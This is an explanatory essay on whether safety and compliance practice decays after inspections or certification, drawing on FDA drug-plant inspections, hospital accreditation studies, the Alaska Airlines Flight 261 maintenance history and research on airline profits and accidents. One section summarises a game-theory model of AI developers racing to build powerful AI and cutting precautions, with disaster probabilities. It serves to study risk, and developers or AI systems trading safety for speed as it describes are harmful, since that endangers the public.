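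A rich buyer doesn't guarantee renewal either. Pfizer bought Hospira, a maker of injectable drugs, in 2015. According to Redica Systems, which sells data on drug inspections, the FDA sent Pfizer's chief executive a warning letter in 2017 about long-standing problems at Hospira. Hospira was already a large firm, and Pfizer had far more money. One case can't disprove an average effect, but this one suggests that renewal depends on what the new owner does and not just on the sale.

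### When the FDA stopped visiting

The COVID-19 pandemic was close to an experiment on what happens without inspections. The FDA halted most visits to overseas plants in 2020 and was slow to resume them. Cuddy, Lu and Ridley (2023), in *FDA Global Drug Inspections*, found that the agency carried out 79% fewer foreign inspections and 35% fewer domestic ones in 2022 than in 2019. Drug production and imports did not fall by as much.

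Plants did much worse in the inspections that did take place. In 2019, 14% of domestic and 9% of foreign inspections ended in official action, and both shares had doubled by 2021, according to *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023). The FDA was announcing its visits in advance, which should have helped the plants, if anything.

Some of this apparent decay may arise because the FDA had also changed which plants it visited. The plants it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of objectionable conditions as those it did not inspect. Suppose that plants with a bad history have a 20% chance of official action and others have a 5% chance. If the share of visits going to plants with a bad history rose from 30% to 60%, the overall rate would rise from 9.5% to 14%, about half the increase needed to double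 it, even if no plant had changed. Selection by past record could explain nearly all of a doubling only if plants with clean records almost never faced official action. The FDA may also have known of other warning signs, such as complaints, so selection could explain more than past records alone would.

Later figures don't fit steady deterioration very well. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to the FDA, only 6% of sites inspected worldwide in the previous year had serious problems. If plants had kept getting worse between inspections, the rate should have stayed high while investigators worked through the backlog. Problems may have been counted differently in the earlier figures, so the 6% isn't decisive, but it makes selection a more likely explanation for a good part of the jump in 2021.

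### Monthly data from two hospitals

FDA records show how a plant is doing perhaps once every year and a half, too rarely to reveal whether practice falls in the week after investigators leave or declines slowly until they return. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the same organisation frequently, as two hospitals in Abu Dhabi did.

Both hospitals sought accreditation from Joint Commission International (JCI), a non-profit organisation that assesses hospitals outside the United States. JCI's surveyors visit every three years to watch staff at work, interview people and read medical records. Devkaran and O'Farrell (2014), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance*, followed a private 150-bed hospital through its survey in December 2009. Their 48 months of data cover the year before the survey and the three years after it, during which JCI did no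 monitoring.

Each month, physicians audited a random 24% of patient records without knowing the purpose of the study. They checked 23 measures, such as whether a nurse had assessed the patient within 24 hours of admission, whether staff had marked the site of an operation and whether the patient had signed consent forms. Over the four years, they audited 12,000 records and made 276,000 observations.

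Devkaran and O'Farrell used a method called interrupted time series analysis. It fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, then compares them. The first line also serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the event. Their equation was:

compliance = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (0 before the survey, 1 after) + β₃ × (months since the survey) + error

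Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the monthly trend before the survey, β₂ is the immediate change at the survey, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Averaged across all 23 measures, compliance started at about 75% (β₀ = 75.41), rose by 2.19 percentage points a month while the hospital prepared (β₁), and dropped by 3.95 points after the survey (β₂). The monthly trend also fell by 2.16 points (β₃), to almost zero.

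The last figure is the change from the earlier trend, although the article once describes it as a fall of 2.16 points a month after accreditation. The earlier trend was a rise of 2.19 points a month, so the later trend was a rise of 0.03 points a month, which is practically flat. A monthly fall of 2.16 points would have added up to 78 points over three years. Devkaran and O'Farrell concluded that performance dropped after the survey but did not keep falling.

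The drop is doubtful because the model fits a straight line to compliance, which can't exceed 100%. A line that starts at 75.41% and gains 2.19 points a month passes 100% at about the time of the survey. Six of the 23 measures had a statistically significant drop. For two of them, the model used month-to-month changes, which makes the estimates harder to interpret. The table below shows the other four and the average of all 23. The last two columns are calculated from the published estimates.

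| Measure | Start | Gain per month | Estimated drop | Line at the survey | Line after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent forms for surgery | 87.9% | 1.21 | 2.70 | 102.4% | 99.7% |
| Consent forms for anaesthesia and sedation | 55.2% | 5.02 | 15.42 | 115.4% | 100.0% |
| Anaesthesia care plans | 77.4% | 2.61 | 11.68 | 108.8% | 97.1% |
| Explaining anaesthesia to patients | 67.2% | 3.75 | 12.83 | 112.2% | 99.4% |
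| Average of all 23 measures | 75.4% | 2.19 | 3.95 | 101.7% | 97.7% |

The largest of the four reported drops, more than 15 points for anaesthesia consent forms, starts from an impossible 115% and ends at 100%. The hospital most likely improved quickly, reached nearly full compliance before the surveyors came and stayed there. The straight line kept climbing after compliance levelled off, so the method recorded a fall.

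Some of the fall may still be real. Five years later, *Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*, by Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues, compared graphs of the monthly scores and still described a drop at this hospital after its survey. It gave the hospital's average compliance as 79.5% before the survey and 93% afterwards. Because 93% is lower than the 98% or so that the equation implies, compliance probably did settle somewhat below its peak, though the published estimates are a poor guide to how far it fell.

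Devkaran and O'Farrell published a second analysis of the same hospital in 2015, using 27 measures. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, a systematic review, reports that accreditation had a significant negative effect on 48% of them. Much of this effect was a decrease in slope, which occurs when a measure rises steeply before a survey and then levels off near 100%. Compliance stayed at around 90% for the three years after the survey, about 20 percentage points above its level at the beginning of 2009.

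### Three surveys at a larger hospital

The 2019 study followed a 650-bed public hospital for eight years, through surveys in 2008, 2011 and 2014. Staff checked 27 measures every month in a random 10% of patient records. Average compliance was 89.2% before the first survey, 95.2% after it, 96.3% after the second and 97.4% after the third. The scores also varied less from month to month after each survey.

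The level of compliance did not drop significantly after any of the three surveys. After the first, it rose slightly, though not significantly, and the upward trend then flattened. It fell slightly after the other two, but those drops could have been due to chance.

Devkaran and colleagues did not find that compliance rose before the second and third surveys and fell after them, as it should have if staff had been performing mainly for the surveyors. They concluded that a hospital that reaches a high level after its first survey is very likely to keep it. The absence of a fall is the stronger part of the evidence, because high scores had little room to rise before a survey but plenty of room to fall afterwards.

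The two hospitals are weak evidence about hospitals in general. Both were large acute hospitals in the same wealthy city, and both prepared by following JCI's guide. Neither study had a comparison hospital without accreditation, so other changes could explain some of the improvement. The lead researcher worked in quality and patient safety for the group that owned the first hospital, and one of her co-authors held a similar post at the second. People in such jobs have better access to data than outsiders, but they also have a reason to hope accreditation works.

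Most of the measures concern what staff wrote down. A missing pain assessment may mean that nobody asked the patient, or that a nurse asked and didn't record the answer. Better records may reflect better record-keeping more than better care. Outcomes such as deaths and infections after surgery did not change significantly at the first hospital, but they were already so rare there that an improvement would have been hard to detect.

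### Falling without going back to the start

Even if the whole 3.95-point drop at the first hospital was real, it was small compared with the earlier gain. Compliance had risen by roughly 25 points in a year, so the hospital lost about a sixth of its improvement. This still counts as backsliding, but measured compliance was higher in 2011 than in January 2009.

The right comparison depends on how the certificate is used. An insurer deciding whether accreditation is worth paying for should compare the hospital's performance with its performance before accreditation or, better, with that of similar hospitals that never sought it. A patient who relies on the certificate as a description of ordinary care needs to know how far practice is below its level on survey day. If the standard is the minimum for safety, falling even slightly below it can be dangerous, even if care was much worse before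 accreditation.

In the logarithmic model, a drug plant slips quickly at first and then more and more slowly, somewhat like the drop and plateau seen in hospitals. However, the researchers chose that shape in advance, and the FDA inspects plants too rarely to confirm it. If the hospital pattern holds in drug plants, a plant that has gone four years without an inspection may be hardly worse than one that has gone two.

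The hospitals kept auditing themselves between inspections, an advantage that many drug plants may lack. JCI did not inspect the first hospital for three years, but the hospital's own physicians audited about a quarter of patient records every month. These audits supplied the study's data and may also have kept compliance from falling. In the example with 100 routines, the physicians would be the managers who find and repair some of the lapses each month. Nobody has published a similar monthly series for an accredited hospital that stopped checking itself after the surveyors left.

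## Aviation maintenance: rules loosened step by step with approval

The rules by which inspectors judged drug plants and hospitals stayed largely the same while practice improved or worsened. An airline can also get its rules changed. Its maintenance programme sets how often mechanics must do each task, and the airline can lengthen these intervals as it gains experience, often with approval from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Approved extensions contributed to the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261.

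On 31 January 2000, Flight 261, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, was flying from Puerto Vallarta in Mexico to San Francisco when it dived into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board. The crew had lost control of the horizontal stabiliser, the winglike surface on the tail that sets the plane's angle of flight. On an MD-83, a motor tilts the stabiliser by turning a jackscrew, a screw about two feet long, inside a fixed nut. The nut's threads wear down with use, so mechanics have to grease them regularly. Because no other part does the same job if the threads fail, mechanics also have to check them for wear by measuring how far the screw can shift within the nut. On Flight 261, about 90% of the thread thickness had worn away before the rest sheared off.

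The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded that mechanics had not greased the jackscrew enough. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, lists as contributing causes that Alaska Airlines had lengthened the intervals for both greasing and wear checks, that the FAA had approved this, and that the design had no backup if the threads failed.

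### Eleven years of changes

The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the full accident report, gives the history of both intervals:

| Year | Greasing interval (flight hours) | Wear-check interval (flight hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | no change recorded |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 (26 months) |
| 1991 | 1,200 | no change recorded |
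| 1994 | 1,600 | no change recorded |
| 1996 | about 2,550 (8 months) | about 9,550 (30 months) |
| 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

The greasing interval grew fivefold between 1987 and 1996, although no single step more than doubled it. The wear-check interval nearly doubled between 1985 and 1996. (The letter to the FAA describes this as an increase of "almost 200 percent" and puts the last step at 55%, but its own figures give 91% and 49%.)

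Part of the last increase in the wear-check interval happened without anyone requesting it. Alaska had stopped counting flight hours for this check and counted only months, while its planes were flying more each month. At the 1996 rate of about 318 hours a month, the old 26-month interval would already have grown from 6,400 flight hours to about 8,300. The four extra months added only about 1,300 more. Threads wear when a plane flies, so a limit set only in months allows more wear between checks when an airline flies its planes more. Every other US airline flying these aircraft also had a limit in flight hours.

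The manufacturer also lengthened the greasing interval it recommended. A 1964 Douglas document specified greasing every 300 to 350 hours, but the company's maintenance planning documents allowed 600 to 900. From 1988, Alaska's interval exceeded 900 hours. The manufacturer then raised its recommendation to 3,600 hours, and in 1996 Alaska used that figure to justify its longest interval yet.

### How the two extensions compounded

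Greasing more often than necessary gives mechanics room for mistakes. Suppose grease protects the threads for 3,000 hours. The figure is invented, but the NTSB did find that greasing about every 2,550 hours had worked across most of Alaska's fleet. On the 1987 schedule, mechanics could botch five greasings in a row without the threads running dry. On the 1996 schedule, one botched greasing would leave them dry for 2,100 hours. If mechanics botched 5% of greasings at random, the chance of a dry spell after any good greasing would rise from about one in 64 million to one in 20.

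The real difference was certainly smaller, because mistakes tend to repeat. The same mechanic may do the job badly each time, or the same fitting may stay blocked. The FAA's account of the accident, *Alaska Airlines Flight 261, N963AS*, emphasises that dried residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the nut. More frequent greasing would have helped less if the grease could not get in, though it would have given mechanics more chances to notice the blockage.

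According to the records, mechanics had last greased this jackscrew only four months before the crash, but investigators found no usable grease on the working part of the screw. The mechanic responsible thought the job took about an hour, while Boeing estimated more than four. The NTSB concluded that he had missed or botched that greasing, and that earlier ones had probably failed too. Flight 261 therefore involved both an approved loosening of the rule and workers who fell short of it, and the looser rule made their lapses much more dangerous.

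The wear check should have revealed the result. In September 1997 mechanics measured a movement of 0.040 inches, the maximum allowed, and planned to replace the nut. Three days later, other mechanics repeated the test, got 0.033 inches five times and returned the plane to service. Both readings were within the limit. But the designers originally expected a movement of just 0.0265 inches after 30,000 flight hours, and this plane had flown only 17,699.

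The nut failed just under 9,000 hours after that check. With checks every 5,000 or 6,400 hours, mechanics would have measured it again before it failed, but the next check on Alaska's schedule was due in March 2000, two months after the crash. Even at the manufacturer's limit of 7,000 or 7,200 hours, they would have measured the nut more than 1,500 hours before the crash.

But one check may not have been enough. The NTSB found that errors in this measurement could reach 0.030 inches, three-quarters of the permitted maximum. It also described a standard industry practice of scheduling two inspections before a predicted failure, in case the first goes wrong. A nut that could fail in 9,000 hours would therefore need checking at least every 4,500 hours, and even the 1985 interval was slightly longer than that.

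The extensions compounded because an undetected failure requires both safeguards to fail. Its probability is roughly the chance that the threads run dry multiplied by the chance that they give way before anyone measures them. If one change triples the first chance and another doubles the second, the risk is six times as high. Someone who reviewed only one of the changes would see the risk only triple or double.

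### How approval happened without analysis

For most of this period, the jackscrew's greasing interval grew, apparently without anyone making a decision about the jackscrew itself. Airlines group maintenance tasks into packages known by letters, and Alaska greased the jackscrew at every eighth "A check". When it lengthened the A-check interval from 125 hours to 150 and then to 200, the greasing interval went from 1,000 hours to 1,200 and then to 1,600. Investigators could not determine what justification, if any, the airline had given for the extensions of 1988, 1991 and 1994.

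The manufacturer's 3,600-hour recommendation came from a similar process. The FAA official who chaired the review board testified that the board had considered jackscrew greasing as part of a larger package, the C check, without analysing each task. The board did not consider the earlier 600-to-900-hour recommendation, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the new one. So the 3,600-hour recommendation, Alaska's most authoritative evidence in 1996, was not based on a study of how long the grease would last.

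Alaska reviewed the maintenance histories of five planes from a fleet of just over 40 to extend the interval between C checks, which determined how often the wear check was done. The airline found that two other greasing tasks were unsuitable for longer intervals and moved them to shorter ones. But it did not consider the wear check separately, and the NTSB criticised both the airline and the FAA for apparently treating the lack of any significant jackscrew problems as sufficient grounds for checking less often.

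Five clean histories are weak evidence, because a problem affecting 45% of the fleet would still have a 5% chance of missing all five if it struck planes independently. After the crash, investigators concluded that 3 of Alaska's 34 MD-80s had excessive wear. If the problem had been that common when the airline took its sample, a random sample of five planes would have missed all three about 61% of the time.

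A larger sample would not have solved the problem, because the histories came from planes on the old schedule. They could show that jackscrews survived 6,400 hours between checks, but not 9,550. Those planes had also been greased more often than Alaska's soon would be. A lack of worn threads may mean the checks are unnecessary or the greasing is working, and only the first is a reason to check less often. In 1997 the airline also switched to a different grease. Laboratory tests later indicated that it played no role in the crash, but at the time Alaska had no experience with it on jackscrews over the longer interval.

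FAA spokeswoman Laura Brown defended the agency's approvals, saying that Alaska's intervals were "well within industry norms" and that similar ones had not led to problems at other airlines, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash*. This defence is fair for the greasing interval, which was still shorter than the manufacturer recommended, but poor for the wear-check interval, which was the second longest of any operator of these aircraft and well beyond the manufacturer's limit in hours. An industry norm is also a weak standard when everyone's intervals have been getting longer.

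### Two theories of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation for this kind of history in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails financially; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers push people away from financial failure, and people's own preference for less effort keeps them away from overwork. Both pressures move them towards the safety boundary. As people vary how they do the job from day to day, they learn which shortcuts save time or money, and they tend to keep the ones that seem to work.

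The safety boundary is often invisible, and Rasmussen thought backup protections could make it harder to see. When a system has several layers of protection, weakening one has no immediate effect, so nobody notices. At Alaska Airlines the two layers were greasing and wear checks. How much one person can safely cut also depends on what others have already cut. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, where people handling cargo, passengers, timetables and docking each made decisions that looked sensible within their own jobs.

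The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a related idea, the "normalisation of deviance", in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's design did not allow for hot gas damaging the rubber seals in its booster rockets, but engineers repeatedly found such damage. Each time, they analysed it and judged it acceptable, and the shuttle flew again, so they came to expect damage they had first treated as a warning. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan argued that the engineers had mostly followed NASA's procedures.

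Rasmussen's and Vaughan's theories make different predictions. If Rasmussen is right, practice should move towards danger faster where pressure to save money or effort is stronger, and protections that back each other up should weaken more than those whose failure is obvious. Vaughan's account applies only where people have a history of explaining away warning signs. It predicts that people who have lived through many harmless anomalies will judge a new one less serious than equally qualified outsiders would.

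Flight 261 fits Rasmussen's account better than Vaughan's. Alaska's staff mostly were not looking at the jackscrew, so they were not repeatedly finding wear and deciding it was acceptable. The closest match to Vaughan's pattern came in 1967, when Douglas raised the permitted movement to 0.040 inches after airlines had reported the year before that the threads were wearing faster than expected. But Douglas also introduced the wear check and hardened the screws, so it had not simply got used to the problem.

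There is less evidence for Rasmussen's cost pressure. After the crash, FAA inspectors reported that Alaska was using its MD-80s very heavily to keep up an aggressive flight schedule. That suggests pressure to keep planes out of the hangar, but the NTSB did not attribute the longer intervals to competition in any of its 46 findings, and a growing airline would be busy even without rivals. Rasmussen blamed an "aggressive, competitive environment" for the migration he saw in several disasters.

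People can easily use either theory in a way that no evidence could contradict. Investigators of a crash can nearly always find earlier decisions that saved time or money, and if a company has had no accidents, someone can still say it has drifted but not yet reached the boundary. *New Accident Models* calls drift into failure the "greatest residual risk" in safe aerospace systems, but a study of accidents alone cannot show how often organisations drift and then correct themselves. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduced the behaviour, but this adds little support because the simulation was built with the forces that Rasmussen described. The result shows that his account is internally consistent, not that real companies behave this way.

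A researcher could test the drift theory by recording every change of interval at many airlines, including those that never crashed. It would count against the theory if airlines shortened intervals as often as they lengthened them, or if airlines under heavy cost pressure changed theirs no differently from the rest. Alaska Airlines shortened its greasing interval in 1987 and then lengthened it four times in a row. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of four extensions in a row would be one in sixteen. That would be only mild evidence of drift even if investigators had picked the airline at random, and it is weaker still because they picked Alaska after one of its planes crashed.

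### When a longer interval is an improvement

A serious objection to treating these extensions as a warning sign is that an airline would also lengthen intervals if it had learned that some of its maintenance was pointless, and airlines have learned this. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM)*, a report prepared at United Airlines for the US Department of Defense, Nowlan and Heap (1978) set out a method of building maintenance programmes around how equipment actually fails.

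Engineers had long assumed that overhauling equipment more often made it more reliable. According to WBDG, an online building-design guide, Nowlan and Heap concluded that relying only on a maximum operating age would "have little or no effect on the failure rate". Many complex parts are no more likely to fail when old than when fairly new, so replacing them on a schedule achieves nothing. It can even do harm, since a mechanic may reassemble a working machine incorrectly. The maintenance programme for the DC-8 airliner required overhauls of 339 items at fixed intervals, while the programme for the later, larger and more complex DC-10 required seven.

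Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reports that most of the submarine components studied also showed no relationship between age and reliability, so the Navy dropped many scheduled overhauls. In one case the yearly failure rate rose with age, but it would have taken 33 years to go from 10% to 20%. The analysts warned against assuming that this would hold beyond the ages they had studied, a limit that also applied to Alaska's five maintenance histories.

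However, reliability-centred maintenance does not justify what happened to the jackscrew. Chemical Processing's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* lists the kinds of scheduled task in Nowlan and Heap's report, including reworking or discarding a part before it reaches a certain age and inspecting a part for signs that it is about to fail. The famous result concerns the age limits. Checking the threads for wear is an inspection, and its interval has to be shorter than the time between the first detectable sign of failure and the failure itself. Greasing differs from both tasks because grease does lose its effect with use. An engineer applying the method to the jackscrew would have had to ask how quickly dry threads wear out, which nobody asked in 1996.

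This suggests a way to tell learning from loosening. An extension counts as learning if the people approving it know which failure the task prevents, have evidence that covers the whole new interval, and have said in advance what result would make them shorten the interval again. If they lack any of these, it is loosening, even if nothing goes wrong afterwards. The evidence can come from laboratory tests, engineering analysis or experience, but it can't come from experience alone where a single failure could kill everyone on board.

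The wear-check extension fails on every count. The failure was well understood in principle, but nobody considered it when approving the change. The evidence only went up to 6,400 hours, and no result would have triggered a return to the old interval. Alaska could have run a few planes to 7,000 hours, measured the wear on their jackscrews, and gone further only if it was normal. But it would have needed a more accurate instrument first, because a well-greased nut should wear by about 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours, or less than 0.010 inches over the new interval, and the measurement could be wrong by three times that much.

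The test has to apply to each task, not to the airline as a whole. Alaska shortened two greasing intervals in the same review, so anyone asking only whether the company ever tightened its rules would have been reassured. The NTSB recommended something close to a task-by-task test when it asked the FAA to require technical data and analysis for each change affecting a critical component, along with written agreement from the FAA office that certifies aircraft. An airline could still decide on a change first and then write the analysis to justify it, so it matters that someone independent can refuse the change.

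### Overdue inspections at Southwest

Southwest Airlines failed to follow a rule that had not changed. An FAA order from 2004 required repeated inspections of certain Boeing 737s for fatigue cracks in the fuselage. In March 2008 the FAA announced that Southwest had flown 46 of these planes on nearly 60,000 flights while the inspections were overdue. Southwest had discovered the lapse and reported it to the FAA a year earlier, but flew the planes on another 1,451 flights before finishing the inspections. Six of the 46 had cracks. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and the airline settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

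The local FAA supervisor had allowed those extra flights, and two FAA inspectors reported this to Congress. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2008 that the FAA office overseeing Southwest had become too collaborative with the airline. So a regulator can informally tolerate a lapse as well as approve a looser rule.

No one died from Southwest's lapse, but it was much easier to establish than Alaska's. The order set a limit, and anyone with the records could count the flights and see that the planes had passed it. Alaska's wear check, by contrast, was not overdue when Flight 261 crashed.

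## Whether competition weakens safety practice

Alaska Airlines was using its planes heavily in the years when it lengthened its maintenance intervals, but the crash investigators did not establish that competition contributed to the longer intervals. A single accident can rarely show whether competition weakens safety. Showing that requires a theory of how it would do so and data on many companies that face different levels of competition.

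### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition could weaken safety practice. The model describes AI developers, but it fits any technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

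A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In one case, two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety (s = 1), each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team now has a reason to cut as well. Both keep cutting until s = 0.5, where a slightly better chance of winning no longer makes up for a slightly greater chance of disaster. If one team alone went back to 0.6, it would win only 40.5% of the time, and its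 expected payoff would drop from 0.25 to 0.243.

Both teams therefore end up with half the payoff they would have had if they had both stayed careful, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Economists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. For n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the equilibrium is

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

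| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk here, and so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks, and if all the teams are weak, one that takes large risks will win. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be careful and still win if it is far ahead, but not if the runner-up is close behind.

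The risk falls as µ rises, because skill counts for more than cutting corners. With µ = 2, two hostile teams that knew nothing about either team's capability would choose complete safety. If µ is large and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, since a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

These results depend on the assumption that precautions slow teams down. A team whose careless work led to months of repairs would have less to gain from cutting corners. The model also leaves out regulators, insurers, customers and certification, so it predicts a lower level of safety under competition rather than a decline after a milestone. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others. This would look like backsliding from outside, but their equations give only the end point of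 the process.

### Why safety might pay

Rose pointed out in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) that an unsafe airline may have to pay more for insurance and staff and charge lower fares. Competition could make these penalties heavier, because passengers who distrust an airline can avoid it only if another one flies the route. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* supports this view. Companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates, and misconduct significantly harmed a company's later performance in its market only when it faced such pressure. Thanassoulis's theoretical model in *Competition and Misconduct* (2023) also showed that a market with many small firms need not be prone to misconduct, for example if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

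The financial penalties for an air crash are small. Rose (1991) reviewed the research in *Fear of Flying?* and reported that airlines' shares lost an average of about 1.5%, or roughly $12 million in 1990 prices, in the two days after a fatal accident with passengers on board. After crashes blamed on pilot error, the loss was up to $31 million, a third to a half of it from higher insurance premiums. Bookings also recovered quickly after a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989. For the first two weeks, a third of the people who would otherwise have booked a DC-10 flight avoided the plane, but within eight weeks bookings were within 10% of their earlier level.

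A hypothetical airline could save $1 million a year by cutting training, but the cut would raise its yearly chance of a fatal crash from 0.5% to 1%. If a crash costs shareholders $31 million, the extra risk costs them about $155,000 a year, so the cut is profitable. It would lose them money only if a crash cost them more than $200 million. Insurance covers much of the direct damage, and people outside the company bear much of the rest.

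Share prices may understate how much concern for reputation makes airlines careful, though. If every airline is careful because it fears losing its good name, investors and passengers will treat a crash as bad luck and hardly react. They will also hardly react if they ignore safety. Rose concluded that one could not tell from the existing studies which explanation was correct.

### Airline profits and accidents

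Rose's 1990 study tested whether airlines have more accidents when they are short of money. It followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and related each year's accidents to the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. Using the previous year's margin avoids confusing the effect of low profits on accidents with the effect of accidents on profits. The model also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and changes over time that affected every airline.

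A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures at the accident rate of the early 1980s. The estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average. The same airline had more accidents after less profitable years, which makes it less likely that the association exists simply because good managers produce both profits and safety.

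The effect was strongest among smaller carriers. When each airline was compared with itself over time, the same rise in margin went with about a fifth fewer accidents at the 15 smallest, but showed no clear effect at the six largest. Because accidents are so rare, Rose could not rule out an equal effect at airlines of all sizes. The difference between the groups was clearer for incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident. Each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small carriers, but with more at large ones. Airlines have some choice about which incidents to report, so the large ones may have been more candid in good years. Rose suggested that large airlines might also have greater financial resources or closer FAA supervision.

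This evidence concerns profitability, so it bears more on financial distress than on competition. Rose wrote that the result is not an argument for or against deregulation. The comparison of each airline with itself does show safety getting worse at certified companies, but Rose related the change to profits, not to time since a milestone.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) found a different pattern in data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident, so an airline 30% below its target would have had about 20% less risk than one exactly on target. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents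 as in the 915 accidents.

Madsen based the study on the behavioural theory of the firm, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). He argued that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realising it, so managers who can just meet the year's target may neglect some safety practices. Managers far above or below the target have less reason to do so, because a small saving won't change whether they meet it. This explanation is closer to internal production pressure than to financial distress, because distress should have made the airlines furthest below their targets the most dangerous. Madsen did not measure competition or the time since a compliance milestone.

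The two studies conflict partly because Rose's model assumed that accidents could only rise or only fall as profits increased. If accidents peak around an airline's profit target, the result of such a model depends on the sample. Higher profits will seem to make flying safer if most of the airlines are above their targets, and more dangerous if most are below. Madsen thought this was why earlier researchers had contradicted one another.

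The difference in what Rose and Madsen measured probably doesn't fully explain their different results. When Rose compared airlines with their own averages, she was measuring something fairly close to Madsen's distance from target. A symmetrical peak near the average should have flattened her trend, but the trend got steeper. Madsen's sample also covered a later period and almost four times as many airlines, and the relationship may have changed.

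A study of aircraft replacement suggests that both patterns could exist inside one company. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that after an accident that destroyed a plane, low-profit airlines with good safety records increased their aircraft sales by 55%, compared with 29% for high-profit ones. The researchers think that senior managers of a struggling airline become more cautious because another crash could put it out of business. Lower-level managers may not see how the costs they cut when profits are low affect safety, one of the researchers, Henrich Greve, told INSEAD. Low profits could therefore lead to safer aircraft and worse maintenance at the same time.

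Most later work supports Rose's findings. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found more accidents at less profitable US airlines. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, in *Flying safe* (2025), cite a 2020 study that found the same result for 1990 to 2009. Their own research covered airlines in 70 countries and found better safety where law enforcement was stronger, so a strict regulator may limit the damage from poor finances.

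Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, studied the whole US airline industry month by month from 1990 to 2014. A 10% rise in fuel prices was associated with 8 to 9% more accidents and serious incidents three months later. Higher interest rates were also associated with more of them. Both raise costs for every airline, so these results again concern financial pressure. The fuel result is fragile because it was statistically significant only with a three-month delay.

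Stamolampros also measured competition directly, using an index of how much a few airlines dominate the market. Accidents were more frequent when the market was less concentrated, which is consistent with the race model, but the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. A further test suggested that the economy affects accidents through managers' decisions rather than through unhappy staff. It used workplace safety violations as a proxy for managers' decisions and online employee reviews as a proxy for staff morale. The reviews covered only 80 months, compared with 286 for the violations, so the test was much less likely to detect an effect of morale.

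### What happened after deregulation

In 1978 the United States ended government control of airline fares and routes, which made airlines compete much harder. Rose's 1991 review found that total accidents per million flights were 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before, although critics had expected airlines to skimp on safety. Safety had already been improving for decades, and accident rates after deregulation stayed close to the earlier trend.

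Accidents that began with equipment failure also fell, by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, which was more than accidents as a whole. Their share should have grown if airlines had been skimping on maintenance, as the critics expected. A separate study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but engines were no more likely to shut down. By the standard in the previous section, the longer intervals look more like learning than a loosening of safety practice, at least for engines.

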